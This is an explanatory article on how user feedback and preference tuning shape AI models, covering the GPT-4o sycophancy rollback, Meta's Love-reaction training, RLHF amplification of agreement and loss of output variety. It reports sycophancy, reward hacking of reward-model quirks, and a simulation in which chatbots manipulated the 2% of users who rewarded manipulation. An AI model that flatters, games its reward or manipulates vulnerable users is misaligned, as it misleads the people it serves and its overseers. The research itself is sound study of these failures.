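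The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same signal as the training. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, their ratings will train the model to flatter and also make a flattering model look good in a test. Adding more users would have measured their approval more precisely without exposing the problem. The expert testers were few and not typical users, but they judged the model against OpenAI's description of how it should behave.

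By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company promised to test for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the A/B results are good. It also said it might add an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which interested users would try some models early and give direct feedback. These volunteers would probably be unusually keen. They could be very good at finding faults, because they could describe what bothered them, but their approval rate would be a much less reliable guide to what other users would think.

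### Training on Love reactions

Han and colleagues wanted to learn from users because hired annotators, who follow guidelines, may not share users' priorities. They chose Loves partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. When the share of answers a person loved on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation. Someone who already enjoys the chatbot may both give more Loves and return more often.

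The reward model predicted users' reactions well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in Loves during live tests.

The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama model. All had a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both based on annotators' comparisons. The versions differed only in the weight of the Love reward. In a live test, each answered at least a million prompts.

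| | No Love reward | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loves per million answers (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The version with the highest weight got 28% more Loves, or about 280 more per million answers. Loves rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The test can't show whether people also preferred the hundreds of thousands of answers that got no reaction. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but its answers stayed about the same length.

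Users often gave a Love as they finished a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The reward model learned this association, and training then made the chatbot say goodbye more often. In one example, it answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. The version with a weight of 0.3 sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a person typing gibberish. Both Love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

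This could happen without unusual raters, because farewells would still collect more hearts than other messages if every user in the world pressed a heart at the end of a good conversation. Han and colleagues saw repetitive goodbyes only at the higher weight, where the loss of helpfulness was also about four times as large. The strength of training clearly mattered, since the three versions had the same kind of users and the two Love-trained ones shared a reward model.

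Self-selection may have contributed more to the cheerful tone. Love reactions were concentrated in a few kinds of conversation, including emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. People who use a chatbot for company may therefore have had more influence over its tone than people who use it for spreadsheets. To check this, Meta would need to ask a random sample of users from each group which version they prefer.

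The Love reward was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised proper refusals, since users rarely give refusals a Love reaction. Removing unsafe examples from its training data made little difference, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

### Why another Meta team stopped rewarding thumbs

Another group at Meta builds AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind them. The main reward came from annotators' comparisons, but the team also trained models to predict users' behaviour, including thumbs, Loves and whether a person sent another message within ten minutes.

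In a small study, the predictions for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation mostly agreed with the annotator-based model about which versions were better, but they proved unsuitable as direct rewards. One reason was that people often gave no thumbs-up when a character asked a clarifying question and gave it later to the final, concrete answer, so the thumbs model learned to score long answers higher than clarifying questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good-nights, so the model learned to give flattery and farewells high scores.

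The balance of thumbs-up to thumbs-down also varied by type of use, for example between romantic role-play and making images. If 90% of the thumbs are up in one use and 60% in another, a model can predict thumbs fairly well by recognising the use, without learning anything about the quality of a reply. The thumbs model also relied too heavily on whether the user already seemed satisfied in earlier messages.

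The team had also pushed training too far with version 12. A reward model trained on user traffic scored it above the previous version 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal traffic did so only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long live test, active users' engagement with the characters fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the training had exploited quirks of the reward model, and they now try to keep such win rates below 65%. The main reward came from annotators, so this failure is not evidence against thumbs in particular.

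After this, they used the thumbs-up and continuation models only to help rank candidate replies. A chatbot writes several replies to a prompt, the reward models score them, and the best one becomes a training example if its score is high enough. This limits the damage from a flawed signal, because the chosen reply must be one of a few that an existing model wrote.

Unlike thumbs, the continuation signal covers every user, because each one either continues or stops without having to press anything. But its meaning is also unclear, since someone may continue because the first answer was useless or stop because it solved the problem. It also conflicts with the Love signal, which rewards replies that end the conversation, while the continuation signal penalises them. At least one signal must therefore be measuring something besides the quality of a reply.

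Some changes in the characters' style didn't come from the reward. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was imitating earlier messages in the conversations. Anyone who saw only the finished chatbot might have wrongly attributed the increase to the raters' preferences.

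### Feedback in users' own words

People also give chatbots feedback in their replies. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied this feedback in two public collections of conversations in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from the Chatbot Arena site, where people test models. WildChat comes from a service that gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs, and it contains more everyday tasks.

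The researchers read 108 conversations and marked each message in which the user reacted to the previous answer. They counted praise and complaints, but also rephrased requests and requests for missing details.

| Collection | Second user message | Third | Fourth | Fifth or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 43 of 74 | 26 of 32 | 13 of 17 | 24 of 25 |
| WildChat | 30 of 34 | 24 of 30 | 26 of 29 | 85 of 86 |

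Most of this feedback was negative, and praise was rare. The rates are far higher than those for buttons, but they exaggerate how often users in general give feedback, because the LMSYS conversations came from a set in which earlier researchers had already found feedback, and every conversation in the table had at least two user messages. Satisfied people may also leave early, so those who write a fifth message may be the ones who still don't have what they want.

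Liu and colleagues then used a language model to find feedback in many more conversations. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. The researchers read some of these prompts and found that users tended to praise a model for answering an improper request. In LMSYS, many of the praised answers followed attempts at "jailbreaking", or getting a model to break its safety rules. The prompts before praise had the lowest average quality in LMSYS and the highest in WildChat. This comparison is rough, because the model used to label the feedback was only 55% accurate in a test at sorting messages into praise, complaint and neither. Still, it is a good example of how self-selection can change what a signal means, since "Great job" may come from someone with a hard problem on one site and from someone testing the safety rules on another.

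Training on the feedback gave mixed results. The simplest method encouraged answers users had praised and discouraged those they had complained about. It improved a weak model, Mistral-7B, on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short conversations. It barely changed the MT-Bench score of Vicuna-7B, a somewhat better model, and lowered its score on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests.

The researchers also tried using the content of the complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to prompts that had drawn complaints, either from the prompt alone or from the prompt and the complaint together, and trained the smaller models on these answers.

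| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, prompt alone | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, prompt alone | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Access to the complaint improved results in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons and worsened them in all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess what users leave unsaid may follow these requests less closely.

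Another possible explanation is that the tests missed some of the improvement because a language model did the scoring. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had two models revise faulty answers with and without user feedback. On problems from real conversations, feedback raised the share that the larger model fixed from 70% to 89%, and the smaller model's share from 26% to 53%. A strong model then chose the better revision in cases where only the one made with feedback had fixed the problem. It picked the fixed one in only 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. Improvements in style seemed to affect its choices.

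The results from real conversations are less certain than they look, because another model judged whether each problem had been fixed, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human's. Agreement was much better in a second experiment, where the researchers planted the errors themselves. Feedback helped there too, but for the larger model the judge picked the fixed answer in only 55% of the relevant cases.

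Even telling the models only that an answer was wrong, which conveys about as much information as a thumbs-down, raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 90% and the smaller one's from 49% to 60%. This supports OpenAI's view that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The study left out praise, so it provides no evidence about thumbs-up. It also tested revision on the spot, so it is unclear whether the benefit would carry over to training.

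Don-Yehiya and colleagues had to discard about half of the real feedback because it applied only to the person who gave it. One user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. A system trained on this complaint without checking might give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta, even if the user was sincere and typical.

### Who likes to be flattered

Experiments suggest that many people like flattery, not just those who press feedback buttons, so a better sample of users might not have prevented the GPT-4o problem. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than other answers and trusted the sycophantic model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging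 chatbot and then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

This taste has limits. Almost half of those 500 people chose one of the other chatbots. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that moderate validation improved people's opinion of an answer, but their ratings fell once the answer became openly sycophantic. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an international survey in which people, asked directly what values they wanted from AI, named truthfulness most often. A thumbs-up records how an answer felt at the time, which may differ from what that person would want on reflection.

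*Who's in Charge?* examined Claude conversations for signs that they might distort a user's beliefs or take over the user's moral judgements and personal decisions. For example, Claude might confirm that a user is the target of a conspiracy, or write someone's romantic messages word for word. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Only some users give feedback, so this doesn't show how everyone felt about such conversations. But a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the riskier reply higher.

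Self-selection makes changes over time hard to interpret. The share of risky conversations in Claude's feedback data rose between late 2024 and late 2025, and the researchers list changes in who gives feedback and in users' trust as possible reasons. Averages can also hide a vulnerable minority. In simulations from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), chatbots learned to manipulate the 2% of users who rewarded manipulation, while treating the others properly.

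### How a slight preference for agreement grows

People's liking for agreement may be mild, but training can exaggerate it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. They considered prompts in which the user states something false, and divided the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer scores Δ points higher than every correcting one. Under ideal preference tuning,

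odds of agreeing after tuning = odds before × exp(Δ/β)

where β, as before, sets how closely the tuned model stays to the original. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, which corresponds to a Δ of about 0.2. The table shows how often the tuned model would agree with the false statement if the original did so 20% or 1% of the time.

| β | Original agrees 20% of the time | Original agrees 1% of the time |
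|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 6.9% |
| 0.05 | 93% | 36% |

The raters' preference is the same in every row. Better knowledge offers some protection, because a model that rarely agreed with false statements at the start is harder to push toward agreeing with them.

Real answers within each group get different scores. With gentle tuning, the direction of change depends on which group has the higher average score. Strong tuning gives more weight to the highest scores, so a few agreeing answers with exceptional scores can reverse that direction.

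Raters can prefer the answer that agrees with the user in most pairs without making a model more sycophantic. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where the user's mistake is dangerous. The Bradley–Terry model uses log-odds, which are about 0.2 for each of the first nine pairs and −2.9 for the tenth. The average is slightly below zero, so gentle tuning would reduce agreement.

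Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor answers that agree with a user's false belief. For each prompt containing such a belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more answers, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement had the higher average score, and less often on the rest.

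Tuning on human preferences therefore doesn't have to make a chatbot more sycophantic, and for most of these prompts it would reduce sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models from several developers and found no substantial trend towards more sycophancy over time.

One remedy would be to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false statement. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that stops tuning from increasing such agreement, which equals Δ in the simple case above. Applying the penalty requires detecting agreement reliably, but agreement is hard to detect when an answer only hints at it, and a model under strong training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

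Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own prompts. Someone who believes a false statement is likely to include it in a question and then prefer an answer that confirms it. An independent rater may not share the mistake. Nearly all thumbs and Loves come from the person who asked. Advocates of volunteer ratings see this as a strength, because that person knows best what they wanted, and both views could be right about different questions. If the conjecture holds, collecting thumbs from a representative set of users wouldn't remove the bias, because they would still be rating answers to their own questions. Researchers could test the conjecture by showing the same answers to the people who asked and to others, and comparing how often each group prefers answers that confirm a mistake.

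## Why outputs become more alike

Strong tuning can turn a mild preference for agreement into near-constant agreement. It can likewise turn a mild preference for one style into near-exclusive use of that style. This is one cause of homogenization, a loss of variety in outputs within one model or across models.

Suppose an image generator uses two styles, A and B, equally often, and raters choose A in 60% of comparisons. The score gap is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. Ideal tuning multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.405/β), which is 1.5 at β = 1 and about 58 at β = 0.1. The table shows the result for these raters and for a public that chooses A 45% of the time.

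| Whose choices | Share choosing A | A's share after tuning, β = 1 | A's share after tuning, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The raters | 60% | 60% | 98% |
| The public | 45% | 45% | 12% |

Optimisation determines how completely one style dominates, and the loss of variety in the first row doesn't depend on a biased sample. If 60% were also the true figure for the public, the generator would still use style B only 2% of the time at β = 0.1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this kind of loss preference collapse. In the second row, the biased sample also changes which style dominates, because tuning to the public would have made B the usual style.

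Averaging causes a different problem. Suppose 60% of people always want A, 40% always want B, and the generator has no information about who is asking. At β = 1, people get the style they want 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). At β = 0.1, this rises to about 60% because nearly everyone gets A, but people who want B get it only 2% of the time. Strong tuning here makes outputs more alike while giving people what they want slightly more often. Exceeding 60% would require information about what each person wants, which neither a better sample nor a different β provides.

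Some evidence suggests that real training works this way. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that compared stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, preserved variety, and direct preference optimization reduced it. After alignment, 40–79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA test drew answers that all had essentially the same meaning. Many of those questions have one right answer, which makes this result less worrying. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that a model's outputs can also be more varied than the data it is supposed to match, depending on the model and the dataset.

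### Asking for an unconventional picture

Users might recover some of the lost variety by asking for it. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested whether preference tuning makes this harder. They had a language model rewrite 300 captions of everyday photographs to ask for qualities that people usually rate lower, such as blur, darkness or a gloomy mood. Ten image generators then made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewrite.

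The researchers used HPSv3 to score both pictures against the original caption. If a generator had followed the rewritten caption, the second picture should have scored much lower than the first.

| Generator | What it was tuned for | Score of the unconventional picture | Drop from the ordinary picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | Base model | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux | HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores | 12.8 | 1.1 |
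| SDXL | Base model | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Playground 2.5 | Aesthetics | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Base model | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| Same, GenEval version | Following prompts | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| Same, PickScore version | PickScore | 10.7 | 2.8 |

Guo and colleagues compared the three aesthetically tuned generators with their base models and found that the tuned models' unconventional pictures scored higher on HPSv3. The effect sizes were 0.81 for DanceFlux, 0.70 for the PickScore version and 0.59 for Playground, where 0 means no difference. DanceFlux was trained on a close relative of HPSv3, so its high scores might partly be a result of that training. A separate scoring model, trained to grade qualities such as lighting and detail without access to the prompt, gave smaller effects of 0.72, 0.45 and 0.35.

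Playground's result is the least clear. Its ordinary and unconventional pictures both scored higher than SDXL's, and the drop from ordinary to unconventional was about the same for both generators. Guo and colleagues think this is because SDXL's pictures were poor to begin with.

A large language model also judged which of the two pictures better fitted the rewritten caption. In about 64% of cases, DanceFlux's unconventional picture fitted that caption no better than its ordinary one. Tuning significantly lowered the success rate for DanceFlux and Playground, but not for the PickScore version (p = 0.57). The PickScore version's pictures evidently still changed in the requested direction, though not as much as its base model's.

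The best comparison is between three versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5: the base model and two versions tuned from the same generator with the same kind of training but different rewards. The version rewarded for following prompts departed from convention almost as much as the base model, while the version rewarded by PickScore departed much less. Neither the original training data nor tuning in general can explain that difference, although the two rewards may have changed the generator by different amounts.

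Polished generators don't always lose range. Nano Banana, a closed model from Google, averaged 12.1 for ordinary pictures and 2.7 for unconventional ones. Flux Krea, which its developers tuned to their own taste, did best of the four Flux models, perhaps because it started from a rawer version and was tuned more lightly.

Reward models had trouble with the same requests. Guo and colleagues gave each model both pictures with the rewritten caption and checked whether it scored the better-fitting picture higher. They used the language model's verdicts as the right answers, which agreed well with human judgments.

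| Scoring model | Source of ratings | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | None | 96.5% |
| CLIP | None | 91.3% |
| PickScore | App users | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | Annotation company | 76.2% |
| MPS | Annotators | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | Mainly contractors | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Annotators and Midjourney users | 38.1% |

BLIP, like CLIP, learned from matching pictures with captions, not from preferences. Several of the reward models started from versions of these two, so the reward models' lower scores are unlikely to come from a failure to understand the captions. Training on volunteers' choices doesn't seem to be the main cause either, since PickScore, which was trained on them, did best of the five reward models. Paid raters' choices can also produce the effect, as with attractive faces.

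On a conference poster, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) report a similar test with emotions, using edited versions of the same face. When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 selected the happy face 81% of the time, while BLIP selected the angry one 96% of the time. The poster also describes a feedback loop, not tested in the experiments, in which people get used to polished pictures and then prefer them when they next give ratings.

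### Different rewards, different looks

If optimisation reduces variety, it should do so even when the reward has nothing to do with taste. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro on the same prompts with different rewards. With HPS as the reward, it produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours. With an object detector, which checks whether the requested things are in the picture, it produced simple scenes centred on those things. The researchers describe these pictures as less diverse and less realistic.

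Training with an object detector favoured plain backgrounds as a side effect, probably because objects are easier to detect in simple scenes. Strong colour may have come to dominate in the same way when models were trained with HPS, much as farewells did when Meta trained on Love reactions. The evidence about diversity is weak, however, because it comes from looking at the pictures and not from a measurement.

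Every version also produced physical mistakes, such as duplicated limbs and bent tennis rackets. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures in which only one had such a flaw. HPS scored the picture without the flaw higher in only 53% of the pairs. Most people would presumably notice an extra arm, so these mistakes reflect weaknesses in the reward models more than anybody's taste.

### The Artificial Hivemind and its critics

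*Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) is the best-known study of sameness in generated text. They collected open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, such as writing a motto or a product description, and gave 100 of them to more than 70 language models. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers converted the answers into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and measured their similarity on a scale where identical answers score 1.

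A model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of the model-request pairs. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing phone cases.

These figures need a baseline, because any two sensible answers to the same request will have something in common. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests, which had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this baseline is too low. They found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief.

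A smaller effect remained under the stricter comparison. In one of the original tests, 61% of pairs of answers to the same request had a similarity above 0.8. Among pairs with different ideas, the share was 20% or 32%, depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the ideas. The revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes its own comparison as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

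The two teams also disagree about the study's most famous example. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time formed two main clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 2,150 of the original answers and found rivers in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. The answers were more concentrated than two main clusters would suggest, but there was also a long tail of rarer metaphors. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, which made it an unusually favourable example.

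Nobody knows how varied people's answers would have been. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that constantly makes this comparison may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests online, but stopped because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

The rare answers matter because users may be able to bring them out. Schaeffer and colleagues told 15 newer models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance, and fewer of the answers could be classified. This fits the theory in one respect, since ideal tuning makes disfavoured outputs rare without removing them.

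Neither study compared models before and after preference tuning. Both measured how similar finished models are, so they give little evidence about whether raters, training data or something else caused the similarity.

### Answers that raters never see

People can choose only from the outputs they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper that introduced the Community Alignment dataset, investigates this with a separate survey. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests and picked the best of four answers to each one.

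The researchers had edited three of the answers to express different values, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from a Llama model. Most requests tested one of two contrasts from research on world values. The first sets religion and tradition against secular reasoning, and the second sets economic and physical security against self-expression. A person coping with a loss, for instance, might want an answer that draws on faith or one that doesn't mention it.

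People in every country varied widely in which values they preferred. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests freely and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the side of secular reasoning and self-expression, and only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some leaned towards tradition and security.

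*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* probably overstates the difference in variety between people and models. People chose from options designed to bring out differences between them, while the models wrote their responses freely. Each person's score on a contrast also came from about seven requests at most, so chance alone would have made people's scores vary. Each model's score came from all the requests, so chance affected it less. These problems don't explain why nearly all the models leaned in the same direction.

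This lean makes it hard to learn what people want. Raters usually compare answers produced by running a model repeatedly with some randomness. Only 15% of sets of four answers produced this way included one expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing security values. If every answer is secular, even a representative group of raters can't show that they would have preferred a religious one.

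To solve this, the researchers asked the model to write all four answers together, as "four responses that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the two figures from 15% to 60% and from 30% to 53%.

They also tested whether the more varied sets improved training. Using requests from PRISM, they tried to steer models towards each of the four values with four methods, including direct preference optimization. All four methods worked better with the new sets. One model sampled this way gave better training data than 21 models sampled in the ordinary way. The instruction was to vary values, and the tests measured values, so the gain may be smaller for other kinds of variety, such as humour or sentence rhythm.

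### A preference for familiar text

Raters may also favour an answer because it sounds familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* summarises 2025 work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that annotators tended to prefer the answer that an untuned language model was more likely to produce, even when both answers were equally correct. This is usually called typicality bias. An untuned model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, so the text it is likely to produce tends to be conventional.

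The tuning formula shows how this could reduce variety. Suppose an answer's score is its quality, q, plus a bonus for familiarity, α log π₀(y), where π₀(y) is again the original model's probability of producing answer y. Putting that score into the formula for ideal tuning gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(y)/β)

An exponent above 1 shifts probability toward answers that were already likely. Suppose the original model gives one of two equally good answers 60% of the time and the other 40%. If α is 0.5, raters will choose the more familiar answer about 55% of the time. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 6, and the tuned model will produce that answer 92% of the time. Without the bonus, the split would stay at 60 to 40 no matter how strong the tuning was.

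More raters would not remove this bias toward familiar pictures, and better sampling would help only if the people missing from the sample cared less about familiarity. Volunteers could be less biased than the public, since enthusiasts who have seen thousands of generated pictures might be bored by the usual ones. No study seems to have compared the two groups.

Liking predictable text is also partly reasonable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that improbable text is often defective, and cites research in which making sampling more random increased incoherence more than novelty. One of two equally correct answers can still be clumsier, so some of the measured bias may be a preference for good writing.

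The paper's own experiment looked at language models as judges, which developers often use in place of human raters. Training after the initial stage made the models' writing more predictable but hardly changed how much they favoured predictable writing when judging. This is mildly reassuring, because if newer judges had favoured predictable text much more strongly, each generation of models might have made the next one's writing more predictable.

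### Retraining on the outputs users pick

Preferences can affect a model even if nobody collects ratings. Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt, and users enlarge the one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB consists of such enlarged pictures, and other developers can train on it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when this cycle of generating, selecting and training repeats.

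In their model, a generator produces K candidates, and a user picks one according to an extended Bradley–Terry formula:

P(candidate k wins) = exp(r_k) / (exp(r₁) + … + exp(r_K))

The next generator trains on the winners, and the process repeats. The proof assumes that all users share one fixed set of scores, that the scores have an upper limit, and that the first generator sometimes produces outputs at that limit. It also assumes that each new generator reproduces the selected outputs perfectly.

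Under these assumptions, the average of exp(r) rises every round by at least a fixed multiple of the variance of exp(r). It therefore keeps rising until all the remaining outputs have the same score. The generator ends up producing only the highest-scoring outputs, in the same relative proportions as the first generator. If two styles tied for the top score, the generator would keep producing both, but it would stop producing a style that scored even slightly lower.

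When K is very large, t rounds of selection have the same effect as preference tuning with β = 1/t. In the two-style example, ten rounds would take style A from 50% to 98%, just as tuning at β = 0.1 did. The shift is slower when users choose among fewer pictures. After one round, A's share would be 55% if users chose between two pictures, about 58% with four, and close to 60% with very many.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that when each round of training includes real data, the generator stays within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of the real data, while its average score still rises above the starting level. Their proof requires the selected outputs to make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of outputs users choose from. With four pictures to choose from, the limit is a quarter. The result may also hold for larger shares, but the proof doesn't cover them.

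Suppose half of each round's data is fresh and split evenly between styles A and B, and K is very large. A's share then settles at about 59%. Real data preserves whatever variety it contains, so it wouldn't help a style missing from it.

Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the result with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, using a classifier in place of users. When the classifier favoured aeroplanes, the generator produced almost nothing else after ten rounds. In a second test, the classifier favoured any picture it could classify confidently. This was not meant to favour any class, but some classes were easier to recognise, and their shares became increasingly unequal. When two-thirds of the data in each round was real, the shares stayed roughly equal.

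*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) later relaxed the assumption that everyone has the same taste by adding random variation to users' choices. Without real data, the generator still converged on the outputs with the highest average appeal. This result was unstable, because a tiny change in the scores could change which outputs the generator converged on. But the variation was drawn afresh for each candidate, so the users didn't form lasting groups with different tastes.

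In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) modelled two groups of users with different tastes. Each selection used one group's scores, chosen at random with a fixed probability for each group. They proved that if the two tastes are different enough, both groups' favourites can survive without any real data, in shares close to those probabilities. How alike outputs become therefore depends on whether each selection uses one group's scores or a developer first averages the two.

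Their CIFAR-10 results show that a minority's favourites can still disappear. The table expresses the reported variety as an effective number of classes, which would be 10 if all ten were equally common.

| Share of selections made with each taste | Effective number of classes |
|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 1.03 |
| 90% and 10% | 1.01 |
| 80% and 20% | 1.12 |
| 70% and 30% | 1.04 |
| 60% and 40% | 2.2 |
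| 50% and 50% | 3.0 |

The generator produced almost only one class. If the smaller taste had kept its 30% share, the effective number would have been at least 1.8. This is consistent with the proof, which rules out collapse only when each group's share is large enough relative to the overlap between the two sets of scores. With five equally weighted tastes, the effective number was 5.4.

Users' tastes can also change. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assumed that people gradually come to like what the generator shows them. Without real data, any output can then become the permanent winner if it starts with a large enough lead in both the generator's outputs and users' tastes. With enough real data, the system settles into the same mixture wherever it starts. If tastes drift this way, a representative survey taken later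 would record preferences that the generator had helped form.

These theorems describe tendencies and don't predict what will happen to any particular product. Developers filter their data, add new material and can go back to an older model. The experiments also used classifiers or simple rules in place of people.

### Other explanations for sameness

Similar training data could make models alike before anyone rates their outputs. Most large language models learn from much of the same web text, which may explain much of the similarity between different companies' models. But it can't explain why versions of a single generator differ, as the three versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 did. Researchers could separate the effects of training data and raters' preferences on text models by repeating the *Artificial Hivemind* measurements on several companies' models before and after preference tuning.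 If the models were just as similar to one another before tuning, raters' preferences would not be the cause.

Another possible cause is shared synthetic data. Jiang and colleagues suggest that some models may have learned from other models' outputs, but outsiders can't check this because companies keep the details of their training secret. Raters could still have an effect under this explanation, because if one company trains its model on outputs from another company's model, the other company's raters influence both models.

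Outputs might also become more alike because nearly everyone prefers the same answer, in which case producing it every time would make sense. Jiang and colleagues tested this by collecting 25 judgements for each of 500 pairs of answers, and the judges often disagreed about which was better. Reward models also matched people's average ratings less well on answers they disagreed about.

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly. For text, it was 0.24 for single raters and 0.74 for the average of about nine raters. An average can therefore be quite stable even when raters disagree a lot, whether from taste or carelessness.

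### Experiments that change only the raters

Very few experiments come close to changing only who the raters are.

| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | Whose choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falahati and colleagues | Mix of tastes | Generator and selection method | A classifier's |
| *BA-DPO* | Biases planted in the raters | Balanced starting model | Simulated raters' |
| Kirk and colleagues (PRISM) | Group that picks a model | Conversations and models | Real people's, without training |
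| Hong and colleagues | Reward | Generator and prompts | Rewards of different kinds |
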